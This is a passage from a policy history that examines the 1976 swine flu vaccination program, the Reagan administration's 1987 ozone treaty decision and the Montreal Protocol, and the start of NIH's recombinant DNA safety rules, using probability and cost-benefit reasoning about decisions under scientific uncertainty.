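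More than 40 million people had taken the vaccine by then, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Sencer gives 45 million in *Swine-Origin Influenza*, which probably includes the separate military and veterans' programs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *1976 Ft. Dix swine flu outbreak offers guidance* (2009) reports 500 cases of Guillain-Barré linked to the vaccine. Some of those people would have fallen ill anyway, since about 5,000 Americans a year developed the syndrome. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated that the side effect killed about one in every two million people vaccinated.

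Only one human case of swine flu not traced directly to pigs was found that fall, in Concordia, Missouri. The virus had disappeared from Fort Dix months before anyone was vaccinated, so the vaccine doesn't explain the lack of cases, as it might under the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a warning look exaggerated.

### What the odds would have changed

Mathews and Ford both asked how likely a pandemic was, but Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give a number. Many doctors thought it unprofessional to offer a figure without laboratory evidence, especially in front of laymen. Neustadt and Fineberg respond that giving a number lets others compare experts' judgments, and that two experts who give different figures each have to explain why.

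Some of the scientists did supply figures for an academic study, as a favor to a colleague. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published it on September 30, the day before the shots began. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without precautions. Under the expected-loss rule, a $134 million program that prevented the whole loss would be worth buying if the chance of an epidemic exceeded 134 ÷ 6,000, or about 2.2%. Almost everyone at the March 10 meeting thought the chance was higher than that. If the program prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would rise to about 4.5%, and the members might have split.

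Stating the odds would therefore probably not have stopped Ford from ordering vaccine in March. It would have given him a way to reconsider later. Let p be an expert's estimate in March, and let d be the chance that a virus on its way to causing a pandemic would have produced another outbreak somewhere by September. If no outbreak has appeared, the revised estimate is

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Suppose d is three in four, an invented figure. A quiet summer would then change the estimates as follows, taking the loss as $6 billion:

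| Estimate in March | Expected loss in March | Estimate in September | Expected loss in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $120 million | 0.5% | $30 million |
| 10% | $600 million | 2.7% | $160 million |
| 20% | $1.2 billion | 5.9% | $350 million |

By September the government had already bought the vaccine, and the remaining question was whether to inject it. Schoenbaum and colleagues estimated that giving each shot would cost 50 cents, or about $107 million for the whole population. An expert who started at 2% should now have advised against giving the shots. One who started at 20% should still have favored it, and one who started at 10% would have needed to know how well the vaccine worked. The calculation also overstates the case for the program, because it compares injecting everyone in October with never injecting anyone, even though the stored vaccine would still have been available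 if swine flu had returned.

Schoenbaum and colleagues found that, at a 10% chance of an epidemic, offering vaccine to everyone did not bring the greatest net benefit. A program for people aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. A Gallup poll at the end of August found that 53% of Americans intended to get the shot, but only about a quarter of adults did.

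### Making vaccine without giving it

Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer tied the decision to immunize the public to the more urgent decision to produce vaccine. Manufacturers had to order eggs in March, but the decision to inject 213 million people could have waited. Combining the two helped Sencer get his program approved, but it left everyone from him to Ford two weeks to think about mass immunization.

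Alexander tried again in April, writing to Sencer that the country should make the vaccine and plan for its use but not start giving it unless there was another outbreak. Sabin took the same position in June, after months without a case, and proposed training volunteers who could immunize a whole area in a day or two. At a joint meeting of two advisory committees, CDC officials replied that vaccination would take two to three months while a pandemic would spread in less than two months, and most members voted to continue.

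Neustadt and Fineberg found only one piece of written staff work on storage, and some of its assumptions were weak, such as that clinics would close on Sundays during an emergency. Skeptical state officials said they could vaccinate everyone within six weeks to two months if swine flu reappeared. The program's record gives CDC's position some support. In its best week it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that pace it would have needed about 23 weeks to reach every adult. But people were not very afraid of swine flu by November, and an actual outbreak would surely have brought them in faster.

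Other governments at least partly separated the two decisions. Britain vaccinated high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. Canadian officials recommended shots for about half the population, leaving out healthy children and most adults between 40 and 65.

Neustadt and Fineberg would have wanted Sencer to name a trigger in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size. An automatic trigger would also have addressed his fear that a hostile budget office or a campaigning White House would block a later decision. For officials who will not state probabilities, they recommend asking every expert panel Alexander's question: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? Ford had no answer to it, so as long as Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown, nothing that happened over the summer could count as a reason to stop.

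### The case for going ahead

Decades later, in a news story reposted online as *1976 swine flu vaccine and guillain barre syndrome*, Sencer still said the decision had been right given what scientists knew about flu in 1976. In 1957 and 1968, most Americans could not get vaccine before the pandemic reached them. In 1976 officials had a warning and enough time to act, but waiting for proof would have used up that time. Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little.

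The arithmetic supports the March decision. Even a 1 in 2,500 chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people means 400 expected deaths. If the program could have prevented them all, it would have cost about $335,000 per death. Vaccinating the whole country would have killed about 100 people through a side effect that nobody had yet measured.

The case is much weaker for October, nearly eight months after the last known case at Fort Dix. The invented figure for a quiet summer would also have cut the most doubtful expert's estimate from 400 expected deaths to about 100, no more than the vaccine itself might have caused.

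The odds of a pandemic matter because unnecessary vaccination can do harm, as the Guillain-Barré cases showed. It also reduces public trust in an agency, which the agency will need for its next warning. Reuel Stallones, a member of the advisory committee, thought the only bad outcome was a pandemic without a program, which would mean the odds hardly matter. Neustadt and Fineberg call this view simplistic. They accept that officials can start making vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, but conclude that all-out action without more evidence was a mistake.

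### What later reviews concluded

In June 1977, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that when scientific data are very limited, the health department set key points for formally reevaluating a program. Sencer objected that officials had reviewed the swine flu program in June, July and December 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the June and July reviews could not have changed much, because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the original decision.

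They also thought the government should have had scientists outside the small community of flu specialists check the reasoning. They wrote that OSTP could have done this for Ford, so that he would not have depended on one formal meeting. That seems likely, though an adviser who asked for the odds might have received the same answer Ford did.

The program damaged the people and institutions behind it, and Sencer lost his job. Klein reports that Sencer and Millar later partly blamed Congress's decision to protect manufacturers from lawsuits for the loss of confidence in the vaccine. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination." In 2003 the Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favored a causal link between the 1976 vaccine and Guillain-Barré. The usual estimate is about one extra case per 100,000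 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

In 2009 a different swine flu virus did cause a pandemic. The government ordered vaccine that spring and put off deciding whether to use it, much as Alexander had wanted in 1976. Most of the doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

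## Settling a cabinet dispute over the science: ozone, 1975 to 1992

When Gerald Ford asked a room of experts for objections to his swine flu program, nobody spoke. In June 1987, by contrast, Ronald Reagan's cabinet disagreed about how far to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An options memo showed him which departments backed each choice. On every disputed point he sided with the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), four times against his own science adviser's office.

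### How the chemicals destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, solvents and spray cans. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

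Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the cycle unchanged and starts again, destroying thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. Halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, release bromine, which destroys ozone in the same way.

CFCs last 75 to 100 years in the air, so each year's emissions add to what remains from earlier years. Even if emissions were frozen, the concentration would keep rising until natural losses matched new emissions. EPA calculated in 1988 that holding the concentration steady would require cutting emissions by about 85%.

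### A first round without the president

In 1974, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the hypothesis that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. Ozone was already a political subject because of the debate over supersonic airliners, as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts. Nobody had yet measured any loss from CFCs.

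In January 1975 the Ford administration set up a federal task force on the stratosphere, under the Council on Environmental Quality and a committee of agency research officials that Guyford Stever chaired. In June the task force reported that CFC releases were a legitimate cause for concern. It wanted the government to restrict the two main CFCs by January 1978 unless new evidence removed the concern, so the restrictions would go ahead if the evidence stayed unclear. It left the scientific check to a study already under way at the National Academy of Sciences.

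The Academy estimated in its 1976 report that the eventual ozone loss would be about 7%, with a range from 2% to 20%, and thought regulators could wait up to two years. EPA and the Food and Drug Administration began writing rules within weeks, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in nonessential spray cans. Substitute propellants existed, and many shoppers had already switched. The agencies used their own legal powers, so they did not need the president to decide.

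Congress had meanwhile added an ozone section to the Clean Air Act in 1977. It required EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health. This threshold was low compared with those in other environmental laws, and ten years later it gave Reagan's cabinet a reason to hurry.

Estimates of ozone loss swung widely in between. The Academy raised its forecast to about 16% in 1979 and lowered it to between 5% and 9% in 1982, according to a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology. By 1984 the forecast was 2% to 4%. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which none of the models had predicted.

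### The cabinet reopens the question

In November 1986 the State Department authorized its diplomats to negotiate a treaty with an early freeze on the main ozone-depleting chemicals, then scheduled cuts of up to 95%, with regular scientific reviews that could change the schedule. Two months earlier, the industry's main lobbying group had dropped its blanket opposition to controls and accepted a limit on growth. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had put EPA under a court order to decide whether the country needed more domestic rules.

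Opposition inside the administration grew early in 1987. Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow on the Domestic Policy Council staff, asked in a February memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-out. He favored a freeze and warned that Reagan could end up allied with Germany's Green Party. A briefing book by the National Security Archive (2024) lists the doubters as the Interior Department under Donald Hodel, the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the budget office, OSTP and parts of the White House staff.

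In April the heads of several delegations drafted a compromise in Geneva. It called for a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20% cut four years after the treaty took effect, and a further 30% cut two to four years after that. Several cabinet departments asked the Domestic Policy Council to review the American position before the next round of talks.

The objections were partly scientific and partly about fairness. Interior argued that Europe and Japan should first match the American spray-can ban. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, reminded Secretary of State George Shultz that the United States had proposed this four years earlier and the others had refused. Even after its ban, the United States used more CFCs per person than Europe did, and most of the long-lived CFCs already in the air had come from American production.

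### What officials heard about the science

Robert Watson, the chemist who managed NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, briefed the cabinet council on May 20, 1987. He had organized an international assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which drew on about 150 scientists from 11 countries. The Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* (2025) lists the assessment's first volume among the papers of Ralph Bledsoe, the council's executive secretary. Because the assessment came before the negotiations, Watson could report where a large group of specialists agreed and disagreed. In 1976, by contrast, Ford had heard from individual scientists whom his health officials helped to choose.

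The budget office's fact sheet for the meeting described the gaps in the evidence. According to Reagan Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), measured ozone above 35 kilometers exceeded the models' figures by as much as 30% to 50%. Dozens of ground stations had found no trend since 1960, while satellite data since 1978 showed a significant decline. Drift in the satellite's sensor, a volcanic eruption or changes in the sun might explain the decline. Interpretations ranged from no obvious human effect to losses two or three times larger than theory predicted.

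The fact sheet also described the Antarctic hole, where 40% to 50% of the ozone vanished in spring, but noted that nobody had established the cause. EPA's risk assessment relied on models of slow global thinning, so the American position did not depend on the hole. A panel of the agency's Science Advisory Board had supported the assessment's main conclusion but stressed that only the skin cancer risk could be quantified.

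So the doubters were right that the models were poor. But the models could have been underestimating the loss as well as overestimating it, and the hole and the satellite readings both suggested that they might be underestimating it. The officials had no estimate of how likely either error was. The later options memo told Reagan only that most scientists thought significant depletion "likely to occur by the year 2040" without global action.

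### The economic advisers' estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers was skeptical at first. Its talking points for the June meeting with Reagan, in its *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf and recalled the council's opposition to unnecessary regulation. But on May 15 Thomas Moore, one of the council's three members, had sent Bledsoe a paragraph that the council strongly wanted in the cabinet's background paper.

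Moore used EPA's estimates that a freeze and a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075, and that another 30% cut would avoid 78,700 more. Industry put the cost of a freeze at about $1 billion through 2000, and EPA thought a 30% cut would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Using EPA's higher figure, Moore calculated that the freeze and the 20% cut would cost no more than $13 billion and that the benefits would be about 100 times greater. He wrote that the additional 30% cut "also appears to be economically justified," though its ratio of benefits to costs was much smaller.

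Moore valued the 78,700 lives at $106 billion, or about $1.35 million each. At that value, 992,900 lives come to about $1.3 trillion, and dividing by $13 billion gives the ratio of 100 to 1.

To produce each figure, EPA had to project the growth of CFC use, the ozone that each ton would destroy, the extra ultraviolet light reaching the ground, and the resulting cancers and deaths. A child born in 2075 could live until 2165, so the projections ran for 178 years. Small differences in the early estimates could greatly change the result. EPA's rule of thumb was that a 1% loss of ozone would raise deaths from melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, by 0.8% to 1.5%, so that step alone could nearly double the estimate. A week before Moore's memo, EPA staff had drafted testimony, now in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone*, that a global freeze alone would avert 1.8 million deaths, almost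 twice his figure. The draft assumed that CFC use would otherwise grow 2.5% a year, doubling every 28 years.

The calculation assumed that people would not protect themselves better from the sun and that doctors would not find a cure, and opponents of the cuts challenged both assumptions. The economic advisers replied that having to cover up is itself a loss, because people value being able to go outside freely. Their calculation also left out cataracts, nonfatal cancers and crop damage, which would have raised the estimated benefits.

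Discounting matters more than any of these. Economists count a benefit in the distant future as worth less than the same benefit today. If V is the value of saving a life now, g the yearly growth of that value as incomes rise, and r the discount rate, then a life saved t years from now counts as

V × (1 + g)ᵗ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Moore wrote only that he had used "standard assumptions." His $1.35 million per life, for deaths that would mostly occur well into the next century, suggests that g and r were close together. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that all 992,900 deaths would have come in 2075, that each life is worth $2 million, and that this value never grows:

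| Discount rate | One life saved in 2075, valued in 1987 | Total benefit | Ratio to a $13 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $350,000 | $350 billion | 27 to 1 |
| 5% | $27,000 | $27 billion | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | $460 | $0.5 billion | 1 to 29 |

The budget office's standard discount rate for most federal projects at the time was 10%. At that rate, and with a fixed value of life, protecting the ozone layer would have looked like a waste of money.

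The discount rate also determines how much the scientific doubts matter. Moore's ratio assumes that EPA's projection is right. If p is the chance that it is right, and nothing happens if it is wrong, the expected-loss rule favors the controls whenever p exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. At 100 to 1, that threshold is 1%, so only someone almost sure that the theory was false could object. With the 5% discount rate in the table, the threshold is 48%, and a moderate skeptic could reasonably reject the controls.

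Moore's strongest result therefore showed only that, if society values future lives nearly as much as present ones, the models did not need to be very good. The advisers defended that premise in their June talking points, where they said the country had a responsibility not to subject later generations to needless risks or weaken the economy they would inherit.

The figures became vaguer as they moved up to the president. The cabinet's fact sheet kept the death counts and the costs but left out the 100 to 1 ratio of benefits to costs, giving the benefits only as "hundreds of billions." Beryl Sprinkel, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, had the ratio in his talking points for May 20. In the options memo, Reagan read only that a freeze and a 20% cut were economically justified and that further cuts were justified "in a majority of cases."

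### Shultz forces a decision

The May 20 meeting did not settle the dispute. Within days, newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested hats, sunscreen and sunglasses as an alternative to the treaty. Hodel said the reports misrepresented him. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* describes how the Washington Post's cartoonist Herblock drew the idea anyway, adding advice to dig a hole in case of nuclear war.

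On June 1 Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the cabinet council. He accepted that scientific certainty was "probably unattainable," but argued that a retreat would embarrass the country abroad and that the worst outcome for American industry would be controls that Congress or a court imposed on the United States alone. If other departments had compelling objections, he wanted the matter to go to the president immediately. Meese replied the next day, in a letter held by the National Security Archive (1987), that the council could finish its review quickly and then present the issue to Reagan.

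On June 5 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging an automatic cut of at least 50%. Before the council met again on June 11, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, listed the vote, the court case and several pending bills for John Whitehead, Shultz's deputy, in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987). Benedick, who opposed Interior and OSTP in the dispute, accused them of raising issues such as verification and weighted voting "as part of their effort to prevent agreement." He conceded that these aims were all desirable and already part of the American negotiating position.

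The council met with Reagan on June 18. Whitehead and Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, argued for a strong treaty. Sprinkel was there to present the economics. The photographer's log at the Reagan Library (1987) lists nineteen people besides the president, but not Watson or William Graham, the science adviser, though this does not prove they were absent. Reagan wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers."

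### The options memo

In a memo from the Domestic Policy Council, Bledsoe asked Reagan for guidance on ten issues. An outline from the spring had included the option of delaying all action until more scientific information was available. By June that option had been dropped, and the council told Reagan it agreed that negotiations should continue. Its members differed on the scientific evidence, but Bledsoe asked Reagan to decide what the delegation should seek, not who was right about the science.

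The council was unanimous on five issues, and Reagan approved them all:

- a freeze at 1986 levels on five CFCs and two halons
- a grace period for developing countries, up to 2000
- votes weighted toward the main producing and consuming countries
- strong monitoring and enforcement
- a long-range aim of eliminating "realistic threats" to the ozone layer from man-made chemicals

On four issues the State Department and EPA disagreed with OSTP. Reagan initialed the State and EPA option each time.

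| Issue | State and EPA | OSTP | Other views |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the treaty takes effect | When the delegation judges that enough producing and consuming countries have ratified; Defense, Energy and Health agreed | When enough producing countries have ratified under a fixed formula; Interior, Commerce, Justice and the Council on Environmental Quality agreed | |
| Credit for the 1978 spray-can ban | No; Justice, Health, Energy and the trade representative agreed | Yes; Interior and the Council on Environmental Quality agreed | |
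| A 20% cut about four years after the treaty takes effect | Automatic, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to reverse it; most agencies agreed | Do not schedule it now | Interior: only if a majority votes for it after a 1990 scientific review. Commerce and Defense: automatic, but exempt CFC-113, which had military uses |
| A further 30% cut about eight years after | Automatic, unless two-thirds vote to reverse it | Do not schedule it now; Interior and Commerce agreed | Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, the trade representative and the Council on Environmental Quality: only if a majority votes for it |

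The last issue was trade. OSTP, Interior, State and EPA all supported restricting CFC-related imports from countries that stayed out of the treaty, and Reagan agreed. Commerce was reluctant, but no agency backed omitting the trade article.

Reagan saw the memo on June 24. For the further 30% cut, he chose an option that only two agencies supported, while nine wanted something weaker. His formal instructions of June 25 (National Security Archive, 1987) repeated that the cuts would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties reversed them. The White House kept the decision quiet.

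This memo was more useful to Reagan than David Sencer's swine flu memo was to Ford. It included options that serious people wanted, showed who wanted them, and separated decisions that did not have to be made together. But although one sentence described what most scientists believed and another noted that some disagreed, Reagan could not tell from the memo how likely the doubters were to be right.

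### Why the science office wanted to wait

Graham, an engineer, had been acting head of NASA when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. When he became science adviser in October 1986, scientists doubted he could influence policy, according to The Scientist's *Graham Faces Tough Agenda In Science Post*. His office, OSTP, did not oppose a freeze, and argued with Interior, Commerce and the Council on Environmental Quality that one would spur industry to develop substitutes. But it wanted to postpone any further cuts until there was evidence about how the freeze had worked. On June 9 Benedick had reported that OSTP would accept a 20% cut if a majority of countries voted for it after a 1990 review, but by the final memo OSTP opposed scheduling even that cut.

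EPA's figures gave this position some support. According to the draft testimony, a freeze would avert 1.8 million deaths and a 50% cut only 100,000 more. If a freeze provided most of the benefit, postponing further cuts would do little harm, and better evidence might show that those cuts were unnecessary.

OSTP proposed to wait for evidence of the freeze's effect on the ozone layer, but that effect would not show for decades, because CFCs last 75 to 100 years and the freeze would probably start around 1990. A freeze would also give industry little reason to make substitutes. EPA had convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from four countries, which concluded that companies were holding back because there was no market for costlier chemicals. DuPont expected to sell its best substitute for $2 to $4 a pound, compared with 70 cents for the CFC it would replace. The panel thought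 substitutes could reach the market within six years with enough regulation.

OSTP also took positions on nonscientific questions, such as whether other countries should give the United States credit for its 1978 ban. Formally, it had a vote like any department. In Pielke's terms, it acted as an issue advocate, while Watson and EPA's analysts supplied most of the scientific information. The president's science adviser therefore gave him an opinion on the treaty, but the memo included no separate assessment from OSTP of how strong the evidence was.

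### Why Reagan sided with State and EPA

Reagan did not record his reasons, and participants tend to credit their own side. Benedick, who worked for Shultz, called Shultz's interventions decisive. Stephen DeCanio, then a staff economist for the economic advisers, found in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that economic arguments played a significant role. Thomas later told TIME that Reagan generally supported environmental issues, especially once it was clear that business backed the change and that alternatives had a market.

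Almost everyone accepted the freeze, and most agencies accepted an automatic 20% cut. The state of the science, the economic estimate and industry's change of position are enough to explain those two decisions. The economic estimate also mattered because it came from a body known for opposing regulation. Benedick wrote that it dismayed the opponents and swayed officials who had stayed out of the dispute.

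These explanations account less well for the additional 30% cut. The economic case for it was the weakest part of Moore's paragraph, and the memo does not list the economic advisers among its backers. Industry had accepted a freeze but not a 50% cut. The science was no firmer on June 24 than on June 18, when Reagan did not have the answers.

Two other explanations fit better. One is that Reagan accepted the State Department's recommendations as a package. On the evening of June 18, Whitehead sent Howard Baker, the chief of staff, a letter with State's position on each of the ten items. Reagan then chose State's side even on credits and on when the treaty would take effect, which had little to do with the science or with cancer deaths. The other explanation is the fear of American controls without foreign ones. This fear also favored the larger cut, because the 20% and 30% cuts together made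 exactly the 50% that the Senate had demanded by 80 votes to 2. Shultz and the economic advisers both raised it, and it was in the memo, so it probably mattered to people who disagreed about nearly everything else.

The National Security Archive adds that the Iran-Contra hearings had weakened the administration's conservatives that June, and that Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987. The 1987 operation was at the end of July, so it cannot have influenced the decision, though the earlier ones might have. In its summary, the Archive mainly credits the economic analysis but calls the change of mind "something of a mystery." Without that analysis, Hodel's side might have blocked the automatic 20% cut, but Shultz's department and pressure from Congress better explain why Reagan went further.

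### Scheduled cuts that evidence could change

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. Its terms were close to Reagan's instructions: a freeze on CFCs from 1989, a 20% cut from 1993 and another 30% from 1998. The final text was nearer to what OSTP's side had wanted on one point, a fixed formula under which the treaty took effect once eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

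The treaty required the parties to convene expert panels and review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The cuts would go ahead by default, even if the experts still disagreed when a review came. Under Interior's proposal, cuts would not have gone ahead by default, so the same disagreement would have stopped them. Half the votes could have blocked a cut under that proposal, while canceling one under the treaty took two-thirds of the votes, from countries that also accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

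The automatic cut also met industry's needs. Thomas wrote in his draft Senate testimony that, with a slightly longer deadline, it gave companies "both the certainty and the time" to develop substitutes. If the cut had depended on a vote, companies would have had a reason to delay their research and lobby against it.

Once a chemical was on the protocol's list, the parties could speed up its reduction for every member by a two-thirds vote, with no new ratification. Adding a chemical took a formal amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The 1976 flu program had lacked an agreed time to reconsider and an agreed body to do it, as Neustadt and Fineberg complained. The protocol had both, and a review could lead to tighter or looser controls.

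### How the evidence tightened the treaty

Measurements from aircraft flying from Chile into the Antarctic hole in August and September 1987 showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose. These results tied the hole to CFCs, but they came out just after the signing. In December Thomas still believed that a 50% cut would hold the ozone layer at its current level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

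In March 1988 an international Ozone Trends Panel, which Watson chaired, reported on a re-examination of the ground and satellite records. It found that ozone had fallen by an average of about 2.3% since 1969 over most of the United States, more than was projected at the time of the treaty. It also settled the argument in the 1987 fact sheet over whether the decline was real. DuPont had just told senators that it would keep making CFCs, but three weeks later it announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

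Thomas called for a complete phase-out that September, and in October he suggested doing it within ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Chief Wants Ban on Chlorofluorcarbons* reported that the industry's lobbying group now supported a total ban and that DuPont planned to start commercial production of a substitute in 1990. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, added more chemicals to the treaty and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Congress wrote a phase-out into the Clean Air Act that autumn.

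In January 1992 NASA aircraft measured record levels of chlorine monoxide over eastern Canada and New England. On February 3 the agency announced that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere that spring. Three days later the Senate voted 96 to 0 to speed up the phase-out. On February 11 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would speed up its phase-out unilaterally (Fitzwater 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances*). American production of the main chemicals would end by December 31, 1995, about four years early. In November the other parties adopted nearly the same date.

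Bush acted eight days after a public warning, but the hole did not appear. NASA reported in April that warmer air in late January had stopped the reactions. Some critics accused the agency of alarmism to win funding. The accusation resembles the preparedness paradox but does not quite fit it, because the weather prevented the hole, which the new rules could not have done. But the chlorine measurements were correct, and they justified a faster phase-out whether or not a hole opened that year. Bush also risked less than Reagan had, because substitutes were on sale by 1992 and the unilateral action feared in 1987 was fairly cheap.

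### Recovery

The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reported that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fifth smallest since 1992.

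EPA now estimates that the treaty will have prevented about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That is roughly twice the total in Moore's memo, partly because the final controls went much further than the 50% cut he was analyzing. Both figures compare the real world with a modeled one in which CFC use kept growing, so nobody can check them directly. The evidence for the treaty is stronger than these estimates, because scientists measured the damage as it happened and then saw chlorine fall after production stopped.

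The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that emissions from these exempted uses are now slowing the recovery. The next full assessment is due at the end of December 2026, according to a timetable from NOAA, the U.S. ocean and atmosphere agency.

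## Leaving the rules to a research agency: recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1986

The dispute over recombinant DNA barely reached the White House, unlike the ozone dispute a decade later, which went to Ronald Reagan because his departments could not settle it. In 1974 a group of biologists warned that some of their own experiments might create dangerous germs, and they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work, to oversee it. Gerald Ford endorsed NIH's safety rules three months after the agency issued them. NIH later loosened the rules as evidence built up that the danger was far smaller than the biologists had feared.

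### What biologists feared

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from different sources. They cut each piece with a restriction enzyme, a protein that bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA. Some of these enzymes leave matching "sticky" ends, so a fragment of frog DNA will attach to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies the frog DNA each time it divides.

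The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or E. coli, which lives in human intestines. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, descended from a sample taken from a patient in the 1920s. Biologists worried that it might carry a new gene out of the laboratory and pass it to the bacteria in people's bodies. The gene might produce a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or it might come from a virus that causes tumors.

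Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the alarm to an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned in 1971. Berg wanted to splice other genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and his group considered putting the hybrid into E. coli. Another biologist telephoned him to object, and Berg put off that part of the work. Early polio vaccine had accidentally exposed millions of people to SV40, and specialists who met in January 1973 found no sign of extra cancers among them, though a fuller search remained to be done.

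That June, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that an enzyme could easily splice DNA from different origins. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. They also asked NIH's director to set up an advisory committee, and called an international meeting for early 1975.

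### Asilomar

Roughly 150 molecular biologists, about 90 of them American, met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. Berg chose the final list of participants. Sixteen journalists attended on the condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, opened the meeting by putting gene therapy and biological weapons outside its scope. He reminded participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening, lawyers told them that they could be sued if an experiment hurt someone, which made many of them think more carefully. The next day they voted to end the general moratorium, still forbid a few experiments, and let the rest proceed with stronger barriers where the possible hazard was greater.

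The NIH advisory committee first met immediately afterward and went through three drafts in ten months. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director since 1975, then insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists opposed. The hearing, in February 1976, included lawyers, ethicists and consumer advocates. NIH issued the guidelines on June 23. According to its press release (NIH 1976), Asilomar's recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

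### Graded containment

Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had co-chaired the New Hampshire conference and helped organize Asilomar, explained the guidelines to California legislators in *Testimony/California State Legislature* (Singer, 1977). The guidelines banned six kinds of work, including experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning genes for potent toxins, and deliberately releasing any altered organism. For all other work, they combined two scales.

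| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Special procedures and equipment to limit airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory built for the most dangerous germs |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 bacteria |
| EK2 | K-12 and plasmids so weakened that no more than 1 in 100 million survives outside the laboratory |
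| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals or people |

The P levels describe the laboratory and the EK levels describe the organism. The committee assumed that DNA from species closer to humans was more likely to cause harm. An experiment with random fragments of mouse DNA required P3 and EK2. The same experiment with DNA from most primate tissue, including human tissue, required P4 with EK2, or P3 with an EK3 organism, which did not yet exist.

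The scheme avoided a question nobody could answer. Let n be the number of bacteria that escape in an accident, s the fraction that survive, and h the chance that a survivor is harmful. The expected number of harmful survivors is

n × s × h

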